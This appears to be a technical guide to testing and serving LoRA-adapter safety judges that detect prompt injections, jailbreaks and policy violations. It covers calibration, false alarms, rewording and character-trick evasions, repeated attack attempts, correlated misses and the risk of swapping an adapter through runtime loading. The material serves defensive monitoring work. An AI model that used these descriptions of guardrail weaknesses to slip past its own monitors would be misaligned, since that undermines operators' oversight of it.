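The threshold method above needs only the order of the scores, so it works even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes a judge's operating point, which is its recall and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, from the calibration of its probabilities. Calibration matters when the operator treats a score as a probability, for example to choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost or to compare scores from different checks.

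The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The engineer sorts messages into bins by the judge's confidence in its answer and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of messages in bin b. If a judge is 95% confident on every message and right on 80% of them, its ECE is 0.15.

Hu measured this by prompting six general-purpose open models to flag unsafe content in about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. Half the items were harmful. The table shows four of the six models.

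| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.20 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.37 |

All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's logits by its own temperature, fitted on half of the items. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the scaling cut ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

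Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the messages or any verdict at the 0.5 threshold. It therefore can't reduce the misses of a judge like OLMo-2-7B, which has the lowest ECE in the table but misses more than half of the harmful items. Fitting the temperature is worthwhile because it takes minutes, but recall and false alarms are a better basis for choosing between judges.

The probabilities also need a correction for the base rate, because a judge trained on balanced data overestimates how common violations are. If p is the calibrated score on balanced data, the odds in live traffic are

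live odds = p / (1 − p) × π / (1 − π)

A score of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the live odds are 49 / 999, so the message has only a 4.7% chance of being an attack. If a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the live odds exceed 1/λ. For λ = 50 and the same attack rate, the formula implies that the operator should flag messages that score above 0.95.

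### Harmless messages that look alarming

An average false-positive rate can be low even if the judge flags nearly every harmless message from one group of customers. Kumar and colleagues call such messages pseudo-harm and give medical and legal discussions as examples. A customer who writes "Please ignore my previous message, I found the receipt" uses words common in prompt injections. NotInject, one of the test sets in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), consists of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words.

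This weakness is common. In Hu's tests, even the more balanced models raised more false alarms on XSTest than on ordinary chat. The models that Alderete and colleagues trained on Aegis 2.0 had the same problem. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% at the same attack rate, depending only on the mix of ordinary and deliberately difficult harmless logs, so the detector must have flagged difficult logs at least three times as often as ordinary ones.

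An operator can write 300 such messages for each check, preferably by editing real ones from customers. If the judge flags none of them, its true false-alarm rate on messages like these is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit after zero flags in n messages is about 3/n. The test report should list this result separately. Mixing these messages into the random sample would exaggerate the number of false alarms in live traffic, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also points out.

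### New sources and languages

A judge can score well by recognising where a message came from. If all the attacks in the training data came from one collection and all the harmless messages from another, their formatting alone reveals the label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested linear probes on a language model's activations for this problem, using 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts. Six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text.

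Fomin first split the examples at random, so that every dataset appeared in both training and testing. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. He then held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models the drop was 8 to 16.5 points, and several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, failed to close the gap. Another classifier correctly identified which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time, so the probes could have used differences between datasets as a shortcut.

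Leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy on it by 25.4 points for one collection of injection prompts, but by only 1.2 points for a set called safeguard. Safeguard appears to be the set Goel and colleagues used to test Luna-2's prompt-injection check. Fomin reports that 30% of its prompts are attacks, so always answering "attack" would give an F1 of only 0.46, and Luna-2's 0.94 reflects real skill. But the set is easy even for classifiers that weren't trained on it, so a good score there is weak evidence of how well a classifier would do on harder datasets.

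Abbasi and colleagues found a more extreme failure. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent logs, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains logs of real models. All of the detectors performed at about chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one of the designs reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. The test was harsh because the two benchmarks share very few tools, but a 70B model given only a written prompt scored 0.93 on the same logs. An operator should therefore also run a prompted judge on each new source of logs, because a large gap between the two judges' results suggests that the adapter has learned a shortcut.

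This test takes little compute with LoRA. If the training messages come from six sources, the engineer can train six extra adapters in about an hour of GPU time, leaving a different source out of each. The lowest of the six recalls on the omitted sources predicts recall on an unfamiliar source better than the average from a random split does. *Confidently Wrong* describes an evaluation by Gate AI that also fixes the threshold at a low false-positive rate before testing it on the omitted dataset. A change of source can move the actual false-positive rate far from the intended one, even when the judge still ranks unsafe messages above safe ones.

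The format of a message can affect a judge's accuracy as much as its content. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests injection detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 harmless messages and 250 attacks in each field. It also puts prompts inside structured data, pads them with surrounding text or gives them an official-looking opening. These changes mostly made detectors flag more harmless messages. A judge trained on typed customer messages may therefore need new examples before it can check database output.

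Each language needs its own score because an average can hide poor results in a small group. If 5% of violations are in Thai and the judge catches 40% of those and 97% of the rest, its overall recall is still 94%. Hu's benchmark is entirely in English, so it can't reveal this failure. A simple test is to translate 100 gold violations and 100 safe messages into each major language, ask a fluent speaker to check that the labels still hold, and compare the judge's results on the translations with its results on the originals. Translated text is tidier than what customers write, so a judge that fails this test will almost certainly fail in live traffic, and one that passes still needs further testing.

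### Rewording and deliberate attacks

The same harmful content can reach the judge in many styles. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite chatbot replies in different styles without changing their meaning. Human labels barely changed, but the share of unsafe replies missed by the most affected of four safety judges rose by 24 percentage points. That is 12 more misses in a test set with only 50 unsafe replies, so the exact figure is uncertain. Edits designed to fool the judges caused many more misses, and at least one judge missed every harmful reply.

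*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an even worse result from 6,642 human-verified labels. Safety judges that had agreed well with people in earlier tests were often close to chance when the attack, the chatbot or the topic changed. People labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the easy safe cases were missing and the result is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. The result is more relevant to an operator under attack, because people rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful.

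An engineer can test for this by having a language model rewrite each gold violation in four or five styles, then checking that the label still applies. The useful measure is the share of violations that the judge catches in every style. The same test should include character tricks, such as invisible characters or digits in place of letters. *PIDS-Bench* includes 405 attacks of this kind. Ordinary code can undo many of these tricks before the text reaches the judge.

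Attackers can also reword an attack and try again. If the judge misses 6% of attacks and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 20 versions has a 71% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.94²⁰). Recall per message therefore overstates the protection against a persistent attacker, so an operator may want to limit how many flagged messages one account can send.

If a judge reads the policy from its prompt, the wording of the policy needs the same testing. Lim and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 8B on their 520 financial cases, and its accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 84.2% depending on which of three rubrics was in the prompt. An adapter for a single fixed check avoids this risk if the live template matches the training template exactly.

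Small judges sometimes transfer better than these results suggest. One experimenter trained a LoRA scorer, built on the 2B model Gemma-2, on roughly 1,800 examples of secure and insecure code, then fine-tuned two copies of a 12B chatbot, one on 5,000 insecure code examples and the other on 5,000 secure ones. Training on insecure code can make a chatbot's advice worse on unrelated subjects. Although the scorer was trained only on code, it gave significantly higher risk scores to the insecure-code chatbot's answers to everyday safety questions than to the other chatbot's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a prompted judge, couldn't distinguish the two chatbots, and neither could the 2B model before training.

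The effect was small by the usual standard, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. An effect this small is enough to compare two models over many answers but far too weak to justify blocking a single reply. Within its own subject, the scorer missed a kind of code flaw that was absent from its training data. On a separate set of programming tasks, it ranked the right answer in a pair as worse about 66% of the time, compared with 64% for Sonnet. All of these results come from one 12B chatbot with one artificially induced fault.

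An earlier version of that scorer, trained on different data, had also seemed to work well, but it flagged any fine-tuned chatbot, harmful or not. The experimenter discovered this only by adding the chatbot trained on secure code as a control. Operators need the same precaution, with test pairs that differ in the violation and in as little else as possible.

### Whether the adapters miss the same cases

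Operators often count on one check to catch what another misses. If the injection check lets an attack through, the personal-data check might still flag the reply that leaks a customer's address. How much this helps depends on how often both fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

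where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If each check misses 10% of cases, both miss 1% when ρ is zero, 4.2% when it is 0.36, and 10% when it is 1.

Adapters on the same backbone are likely to share errors because they split text into the same tokens and use the same frozen weights. A disguise that works on the backbone may therefore get past all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports higher error correlations between models with the same base architecture, but it did not test adapters that share a backbone, so an operator has to measure their shared errors directly.

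The test needs cases that two checks should both flag. Suppose the operator writes 200, each check misses 20, and both miss the same 8. The joint miss rate is 4%, and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.33. With no correlation, the operator would expect both to miss only two. Disguised text is especially worth including because one trick could defeat every check at once.

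Putting one of the checks on a different backbone may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues used probes on model activations to compare how pairs of models judged the same false claims. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Improving the adapters is usually a better use of effort. At a correlation of 0.36, lowering both miss rates from 10% to 5% cuts the share of cases both miss from 4.2% to 2.0%, without a second backbone.

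### A formal bound on the error rate

Every test so far estimates the error rate from a sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) instead calculates an upper limit on the error rate from the training data alone. PAC-Bayes is a branch of learning theory that limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. In this paper, the limit depends on how many bits it takes to write down what the model learned. An adapter that takes few bits to write down cannot memorise thousands of labels, so if it fits them well, it has probably found a real pattern.

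Let r be the error rate on n training examples, R the true error rate on new messages from the same source, and |h| the length of the compressed adapter in bits. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training examples,

kl(r ‖ R) ≤ (K + ln((2 + √(2n)) / β)) / n

The left side measures the gap between the two error rates:

kl(r ‖ R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R))

K is |h| × ln 2, plus a small amount for recording the length. Lamb and colleagues write the bound as a minimisation over an extra variable, which gives the same value. They set β to 0.05, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. The certified error rate is the largest R that satisfies the inequality. It moves closer to r as the adapter gets shorter or the number of examples grows.

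To get adapters short enough, the researchers start from a LoRA-like method that trains only a few numbers per layer. Each number multiplies a fixed random matrix that the server can regenerate from a seed. In the smallest version, Llama Guard 3 8B has one trained number for each of its 32 layers. Each is rounded to −1, 0 or 1 and stored in two bits, for a total of 64 bits. But each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to turn the rounded value back into a usable number, which adds 512 bits. The researchers' variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

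The 496-bit difference matters when data is scarce. With 792 training examples and a training error of 15%, the formula bounds the error rate at about 65% for 576 bits, which is worse than tossing a coin, and at about 34% for 80 bits.

The researchers tested five guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on four datasets. Each cell gives the range across the five.

| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary LoRA, measured error | LoRA-GT, measured error | LoRA-GT, certified error |
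|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails the certified rate is close to the measured one, which is impressive for a guarantee that uses no held-out data. Ordinary LoRA gets no useful bound on any dataset because its adapters take too many bits to store. On BeaverTails they take 0.8 to 28 million bits even after compression, or at least 2.7 bits for every one-bit label, so an adapter could in principle have memorised every answer. That doesn't mean it did, and ordinary LoRA has the lowest measured error on all four datasets.

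LoRA-GT loses considerable accuracy on the small datasets, although Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally slight. The 0.6B guard's error on Egida rises from 8.7% to 16.8%, so an operator must accept nearly twice as many mistakes to get a certificate of 36.7%. All five backbones were guard models that could already recognise harmful content. A few dozen numbers may be enough to adjust such a model to a new policy, but probably not to teach a general backbone to recognise a refund promise.

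Most operators can get a better guarantee from their gold set. If an adapter's error rate on m held-out messages is r, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

R ≤ r + √(ln 20 / (2m))

If the judge makes errors on 10% of 500 random messages, R is at most 15.5%. This held-out bound works for ordinary LoRA adapters, as long as nobody used those messages to choose the adapter or its threshold. The same method works for recall if the violations are a random sample. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison, held-out bounds became tighter than compression bounds once they set aside about 10% of the two small datasets, or 1% of Aegis. The compression method is therefore most useful when labels are so scarce that the operator can't set aside even a hundred for testing.

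The certificate bounds only the overall error rate, so a low bound doesn't show that the judge catches attacks. If attacks are 0.1% of traffic, a judge that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1%. If the training labels came from a frontier judge, the certificate bounds disagreement with that judge, not with people. It also holds only for independent examples, so ten overlapping turns of one conversation don't count as ten examples.

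Finally, the guarantee applies only to messages from the same source as the training examples. That source includes the customers' prompts, the chatbot's weights and settings, and its system prompt. If the operator upgrades the chatbot, edits its instructions or launches in a new country, the judge receives a different mix of messages. The old training error is then no longer evidence about the judge's accuracy on them, even though the adapter hasn't changed. To renew the guarantee, the operator needs to label a new sample and run the judge on it once, and needs monitoring to know when to do this.

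## Serving many adapters from one deployment

With ordinary LoRA, a GPU has memory for far more adapters than it has the compute to run on each message. An 80 GB GPU can hold over a thousand adapters for a 3B backbone, but if it runs ten of them on every message, it can process only about five messages a second.

### How many adapters fit in memory

The GPU has to hold the backbone, the adapters and the KV cache. Llama-3.2-3B takes 6.4 GB at 16 bits. If the software reserves 8 GB for intermediate results, an 80 GB GPU has 65.6 GB left for adapters and the KV cache. A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices takes 49 MB, and the KV cache of a 1,250-token message takes 143 MB.

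| Adapters | Memory for adapters | Left for the KV cache | Messages that fit in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 GB | 65.1 GB | 450 |
| 100 | 4.9 GB | 60.7 GB | 420 |
| 500 | 24.3 GB | 41.3 GB | 290 |
| 1,000 | 48.6 GB | 17.0 GB | 120 |

Even the last row leaves plenty of room for message caches, because a judge that answers with one token needs a message's cache only while it processes that message. If each check takes 100 ms and the GPU completes 50 a second, about five messages are in memory at a time.

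Tests on real hardware support the lower half of this range. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 adapters on an 80 GB H100, first with Llama-3.2-3B and then with the larger Mistral-7B. It trained only four adapters per model and copied each one 32 times, but every copy took up its own GPU memory.

If the GPU can't hold all the adapters, the operator can keep the rest in the server's main memory. Copying a 49 MB adapter to the GPU takes about 2 ms at 25 GB a second, and somewhat longer in practice because the adapter consists of 392 small matrices. This delay is short compared with the roughly 20 ms of GPU time that a check takes.

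Two settings can waste this capacity. The first is the number of adapters kept in GPU memory. According to KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, keeps one by default and accepts ranks up to 16. If an operator with ten checks keeps this default, nine checks have to wait while one runs. The second setting is the maximum rank. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, setting it much higher than the adapters need wastes memory. If the engine reserves space for rank 64 in every slot, a hundred rank-16 adapters take up 19 GB instead of 5 GB.

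### How many checks each message can have

Ordinary LoRA adapters can't share a KV cache, so a hundred checks on one message cost a hundred prefills.

By the earlier estimate, an H100 at 40% of its peak completes about 50 checks a second on a 3B backbone, at 1,250 tokens per check. With ten checks per message, that is five messages a second. A product with a million messages a day needs three H100s to run ten checks on each message, which cost about $200 a day at $2.74 an hour each. Running a hundred checks per message takes 24 H100s and costs about $1,600 a day. These figures assume even traffic, so a real deployment needs more.

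The adapters slow the GPU down a little further. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) timed prefill on Qwen3-1.7B with and without a rank-16 attention adapter. The adapter increased prefill time from 38 to 42 ms for 700 tokens, from 88 to 100 ms for 2,048 tokens, and from 413 to 489 ms for 8,192 tokens. These are increases of 11–18%, although the adapter adds well under 1% to the model's weights. Rajput didn't use vLLM, whose adapter code may be faster.

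Claims of thousands of checks a second are hard to interpret without the message length and the number of GPUs. At the rate above, 2,000 checks a second, at 1,250 tokens each, would take 40 H100s. A single H100 at its theoretical peak could run 2,000 checks a second only if messages were shorter than about 80 tokens. Luna-2's reported 100 billion tokens a month averages 31 checks a second at 1,250 tokens each, which one H100 could handle if traffic were constant. A single GPU can complete thousands of checks a second on ordinary messages only if it processes each message once for all the checks.

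### How one batch serves several adapters

GPUs are efficient when they process many tokens at once, so an engine combines requests into batches. Adapters complicate this because requests in the same batch need different weights. Suppose three requests with 1,250 input tokens each arrive together: an injection check on message 1, a privacy check on message 1 and an injection check on message 2. For each matrix the adapters change, the engine does the following:

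1. It stacks the inputs into a table of 3,750 rows, one for each token, and records which adapter each row needs.
2. It multiplies the whole table by the frozen matrix W. All three requests use the same W, so the GPU loads it only once.
3. It collects the 2,500 rows for the injection check and multiplies them by that adapter's A, which reduces each row to 16 numbers. It does the same for the 1,250 privacy rows with the other adapter's A.
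4. It multiplies each group by its own B, scales the result and adds it to the same rows of the output from step 2.

The engine still computes attention separately for each of the three requests, so tokens in one request never attend to tokens in another. After the last layer, it reads the "true" and "false" logits at each request's final token.

Steps 3 and 4 used to be slow because early servers started a separate GPU operation for each request, which left most of the GPU idle (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*). Two projects from late 2023 solved most of this problem. Punica introduced a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) that handles all the adapters in a batch in one operation. S-LoRA added memory management, keeping every adapter in main memory and copying the active ones into a pool of GPU memory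 that they share with the KV cache.

Kliukovkin found that both projects' repositories had been archived, with no code changes since the first half of 2024. Current engines still use their methods. vLLM's source code credits Punica for its LoRA kernels, and the documentation of SGLang, another popular engine, credits both projects.

### What current engines support

vLLM runs requests for different adapters in parallel, up to the limit that the operator sets. The documentation doesn't say whether this includes prefill, where a one-token judge does nearly all its work. An answer on vLLM's forum, under the question *Does vLLM support concurrent decoding with multiple LoRA adapters in online inference?*, confirms that it does.

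Other engines handle adapters differently. According to Kliukovkin's November 2026 survey of their documentation, SGLang can load adapters while it runs and pin chosen ones in memory. llama.cpp, which is common on laptops and small servers, lets users choose an adapter for each request but doesn't batch requests that use different ones. Hugging Face has archived its server, TGI. KServe, a layer that manages engines on a cluster, loads all adapters at start-up, so adding a check requires restarting the service.

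vLLM can also replace an adapter while it runs and keep the same name, which is convenient after a check has been through retraining. However, vLLM warns against turning on runtime loading in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Anyone who can reach that interface could swap the injection check for an adapter that approves everything, and the other programs would notice no difference. Restarting one server at a time takes longer but avoids the risk.

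### The cost of many active adapters

Using many adapters in the same batch adds time, but keeping many in memory does not. Li and colleagues measured this in vLLM with 256 requests in progress at once. Raising the number of different adapters in the batch from 8 to 128 increased the time per decoding step (the pass that generates one more token for every request) from 21.91 to 48.82 ms on Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.72 to 80.04 ms on Mistral-7B.

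Part of the cause is wasted GPU work. During decoding, each request contributes one row to the table, so the batch has 256 rows. The GPU divides these rows into tiles, which hold 16 rows each in the LoRazor example. For every adapter, vLLM starts 16 tiles, enough for the whole batch. With 128 adapters, each adapter has about two rows and needs only one tile, so the other 15 start and stop without doing any useful work. An empty tile takes little time, but the waste recurs for every adapted matrix in every layer.

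LoRazor, a modified version of vLLM, starts fewer tiles and tunes their size. These changes alone raised throughput 2.33-fold on the 3B model with 128 adapters, without skipping any of the adapters' calculations. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from a fault in the software and may disappear in future versions of vLLM.

These measurements apply only partly to a judge that answers with one token, because prefill produces that token and no decoding steps follow. In prefill, each request contributes all of its tokens. If the engine processes 8,192 tokens at a time and messages have 1,250 tokens, a batch holds tokens from only seven or eight requests, so it uses at most eight adapters even if the operator has 128 checks. The backbone also does far more work per pass than in decoding, so the adapters' fixed overhead is a smaller share of the total. The slowdown is probably closer to the 11–18%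 that Rajput measured than to a doubling.

If messages are only 50 tokens long, however, the same batch holds 160 requests, which could easily involve a hundred adapters. An operator can keep the number of adapters per batch low by running many messages through one check, then running the same messages through the next. This delays the last verdict on each message, so it suits logs better than live traffic.

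LoRazor's second improvement is to switch an adapter off partway through an answer and let the backbone generate the rest. This saves computation in long answers but loses some accuracy. Li and colleagues kept the adapter on throughout prefill because switching it off there hurt accuracy much more. The improvement therefore doesn't help judges that output only one token.

### Mixing adapters of different ranks

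Jaiswal and colleagues found a slowdown that does affect one-token judges. They measured the time to the first token, which is a one-token judge's whole response time. When a Llama 7B server handled rank-8 and rank-128 adapters together, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests took at least 84% longer than on a server handling the same number of requests with only rank-8 adapters.

The kernels cause some of this. Punica's kernel pads every adapter in a batch to the highest rank present, so a rank-8 adapter batched with a rank-128 one needs as much computation. S-LoRA's kernel pads less, but the highest rank still determines how it divides the work. Rank-8 requests probably also wait behind the slower rank-128 ones. When each ran alone, a rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as a rank-8 adapter to read 2,000 tokens.

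The nearly threefold slowdown is surprisingly large. A rank-128 adapter on the four attention matrices of Llama 7B has about 134 million weights, or 2% of the model, so the extra arithmetic can't explain it. The researchers built their own system, LoRAServe, on S-LoRA's code, and newer kernels may handle high ranks better.

Among the public adapters in Kliukovkin's census, 41% had rank 16, 21% had rank 32, 19% had rank 64 and 12% had rank 8. But an operator who trains all the checks can give them the same rank. If one difficult check needs rank 128, it is better to put it on its own GPU or merge it into a separate copy of the backbone. LoRAServe automates a similar arrangement across a cluster by grouping adapters of similar rank on the same servers. It needed up to 50% fewer GPUs than S-LoRA to meet the same response-time target.

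Jaiswal and colleagues also report that five of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of the requests at the company they studied. They suggest merging those five into dedicated models. Safety checks that all run on every message receive equal traffic, but an operator who runs two checks on every message and twenty others only before a payment could merge the two into dedicated models.

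### Activated LoRA

Better kernels make each prefill faster, but a hundred checks still require a hundred prefills. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras et al., 2025) changes the adapter so that one prefill is enough for all of them.

An activated adapter does nothing until a short trigger sequence appears in the input. If the trigger starts at position t₀, then for the token at position t each adapted matrix computes

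h_t = W·x_t for t < t₀

h_t = W·x_t + s·BA·x_t for t ≥ t₀

No adapter is active before the trigger, so the message's keys and values are the same whichever adapter comes later. The engine processes the message once with the backbone alone and stores the KV cache. For each check, it then adds the trigger and the check's question, switches on that check's adapter, and processes only the added tokens. These tokens can attend to the whole message through the cache.

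Different checks can share a message's cached keys and values only if the message comes before the question in the prompt, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If the prompt opens with "Does this reply promise a refund?", the keys and values for every token of the message depend on that question, and a check with another question can't reuse them. A fixed introduction can still precede the message, as long as it's identical for every check.

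The table shows the savings for a 1,250-token message and 20 tokens of trigger and question per check. The speeds again assume 40% of an H100's peak.

| Checks per message | Tokens processed, ordinary LoRA | Tokens processed, activated LoRA | Messages a second, ordinary | Messages a second, activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,270 | 1,270 | 49 | 49 |
| 5 | 6,350 | 1,350 | 10 | 46 |
| 10 | 12,700 | 1,450 | 5 | 43 |
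| 100 | 127,000 | 3,250 | 0.5 | 19 |

With a hundred checks on one message, one H100 could complete about 1,900 checks a second instead of 50. The KV cache for the message and all its checks shrinks from 14.6 GB to under 0.4 GB.

The last row probably overstates the speed. The final 2,000 tokens are split among a hundred different adapters, 20 tokens each, much like the workload that slowed vLLM down in the LoRazor tests. If this added 50 ms per message, the speed would fall from 19 messages a second to about 10, which would still be 20 times as fast as ordinary LoRA.

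### How accurate activated adapters are

An activated adapter's task is harder than an ordinary one's because it has to use keys and values that the backbone computed without information about the check. An ordinary adapter can pick out whatever is relevant to its check while it processes the message. Greenewald and colleagues found that an activated adapter sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate, although they never used a rank above 32. Doubling the rank from 16 to 32 doubles the adapter's memory, which still leaves room for hundreds of adapters.

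They trained both kinds of adapter on the same data and compared them. The table leaves out the tasks that don't resemble a check.

| Task and measure | Backbone | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts caught | Granite 3.2 8B | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged as jailbreaks | Granite 3.2 8B | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Whether documents can answer a single question, F1 | Granite 3.2 8B | 77.4 | 82.2 |
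| The same for a conversation, F1 | Granite 3.2 8B | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Certainty of an answer on a 0–9 scale, average error | Granite 3.2 8B | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Bengali hate speech, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Bengali hate speech, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 85.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The activated adapter misses 13.7% of jailbreak attempts, a third more than the ordinary adapter's 10.2%, though Greenewald and colleagues describe the difference as very small. The test set has 3,282 prompts, and the published rates imply that about half are attacks, so the activated adapter missed nearly 60 more. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. A different training seed might change it, since the comparison seems to use one adapter of each kind.

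The hate-speech results instead favor activated LoRA, but its 15-point gain on the 8B model is weak evidence. The ordinary adapter scored 16 points lower on the 8B than on the 3B, which suggests that something went wrong in training it. Across all 28 combinations of task and model in those experiments, the median difference between activated and ordinary LoRA was zero.

Activated adapters did much worse than ordinary ones on some tasks with longer outputs. On one that involved altering Hindi sentences, the 8B model scored 86% with an ordinary adapter and 35% with an activated one. A judge that outputs one token doesn't have this problem. On multiple-choice tasks, activated adapters scored 3 points higher than ordinary ones on average. An operator can reasonably expect similar accuracy on most checks, but should compare recall at the chosen false-positive rate, because accuracies as close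 as 92.5% and 94.3% can conceal a loss of recall like the one on jailbreaks.

### How much time it saves

The published speed tests cover a slightly different case, in which the adapter checks an answer from a chatbot that is itself the backbone. The cache already exists when the check starts, so even the first check skips the long prefill. On seven models of up to 14 billion weights, Greenewald and colleagues found that activated adapters were 2 to 7 times as fast for prompts of 250 tokens, and over 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts. A company that rents its chatbot through an API has no cache to reuse, so it gets only the savings shown in the table of tokens above.

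*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) builds activated LoRA into a modified vLLM and reports that it was up to 58 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. That maximum comes from a 123B model on eight H100s with a 65,000-token prompt, and both the model and the prompt are much larger than in a typical safety check. With 1,024-token prompts, the engine found 84% of the adapter's input in the cache, compared with none for ordinary LoRA.

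In a test with five adapters running in parallel, the ordinary adapters also delayed the chatbot's next turn because their long prefills filled the queue. If the checks and the chatbot share a GPU, customers would get slower replies even when the checks run in the background.

The gains disappear if the cache overflows. When requests arrive faster than the engine can finish them, it overwrites old cache entries, and the next check has to process the message again. On one H100, the cache for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B could hold 351,104 tokens, enough for about 280 messages of 1,250 tokens but only five agent logs of 65,000. For long logs, the operator should send all the checks on one log together instead of spreading them over time.

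### Engine support for activated LoRA

Training an activated adapter is easy because PEFT, Hugging Face's standard adapter library, supports it, but serving one is harder. In June 2025, Thomas Parnell of IBM, one of the method's inventors, offered serving code to vLLM from his account, tdoublep (2025), in *[Model] Activated LoRA*. In his example, a certainty check on a 139-token conversation took 128 tokens from the cache and processed only 11.

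A vLLM maintainer replied that LoRA has many variants and the project can maintain only the commonly used ones. After consulting others, he rejected the proposal, and it closed automatically on February 9, 2026. An operator who wants to load activated adapters into vLLM as ordinary, separate files therefore has to maintain a modified version of the engine.

IBM publishes a tool that builds adapters, preferably activated ones, into a single model that runs on both vLLM and Hugging Face's software. Special tokens in the prompt switch the adapters on. IBM's *Granite Switch 4.1 8B Preview* (2026) contains 12 adapters, some of them for safety checks, and the smaller *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview* (2026) also contains 12. llama.cpp's *model : Granite-Switch Architecture* adds an early version for CPUs.

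The drawback is that the adapters are no longer separate files, so retraining one check means rebuilding and reloading the combined model. The tool also works with IBM's Granite models, so an operator with adapters for Llama would have to retrain them all.

Unmodified vLLM can get the same saving with a single pooled adapter, as long as the message comes before the questions. The operator can no longer update each check independently, but doesn't have to maintain special software. This is probably the easiest option at the moment for running ten or more checks on every message.

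*Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes ToRA, a research system for companies that run their own chatbot. Its safety adapter shares the chatbot's weights and KV cache and checks each token as the chatbot generates it. ToRA could therefore stop an unsafe reply partway through, whereas an activated adapter normally checks a finished reply.

### Reusing the cache with ordinary adapters

An operator with a set of ordinary adapters could skip the retraining and give them the backbone's cache. The cached keys and values would differ slightly from those each adapter would have computed itself. Rajput tested how much this difference matters.

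In one experiment, two rank-16 adapters were trained on Qwen3-1.7B, one to answer questions from supplied documents and one to solve school mathematics problems. The base model first processed the prompt without an adapter. The adapter was then applied only to the prompt's last token and while the model generated the answer.

| Task | Backbone alone | Adapter, own cache | Adapter, backbone's cache |
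|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, about 655 tokens | 8.4 | 54.4 | 49.8 |
| Questions, 2,000 tokens | 42.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions, 8,000 tokens | 43.3 | 72.5 | 67.9 |

Mathematics is scored by the percentage of correct answers, and question answering by F1. Reusing the cache preserved 75–90% of the adapter's improvement. The size of the loss is uncertain. With a second training seed, the mathematics score fell by only 0.8 points, and the question-answering adapter lost nothing on 700-token documents.

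A one-token judge would probably lose more, because its adapter would act on exactly one token before the verdict. Rajput's adapters stayed on throughout the answer, so they could influence every token of a long calculation. There is no sign that letting the adapter process the whole question as well would help. In the mathematics test, doing so lowered the score by 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for reusing everything up to the last token. Both differences are within the range of chance, so it isn't clear that it makes things worse.

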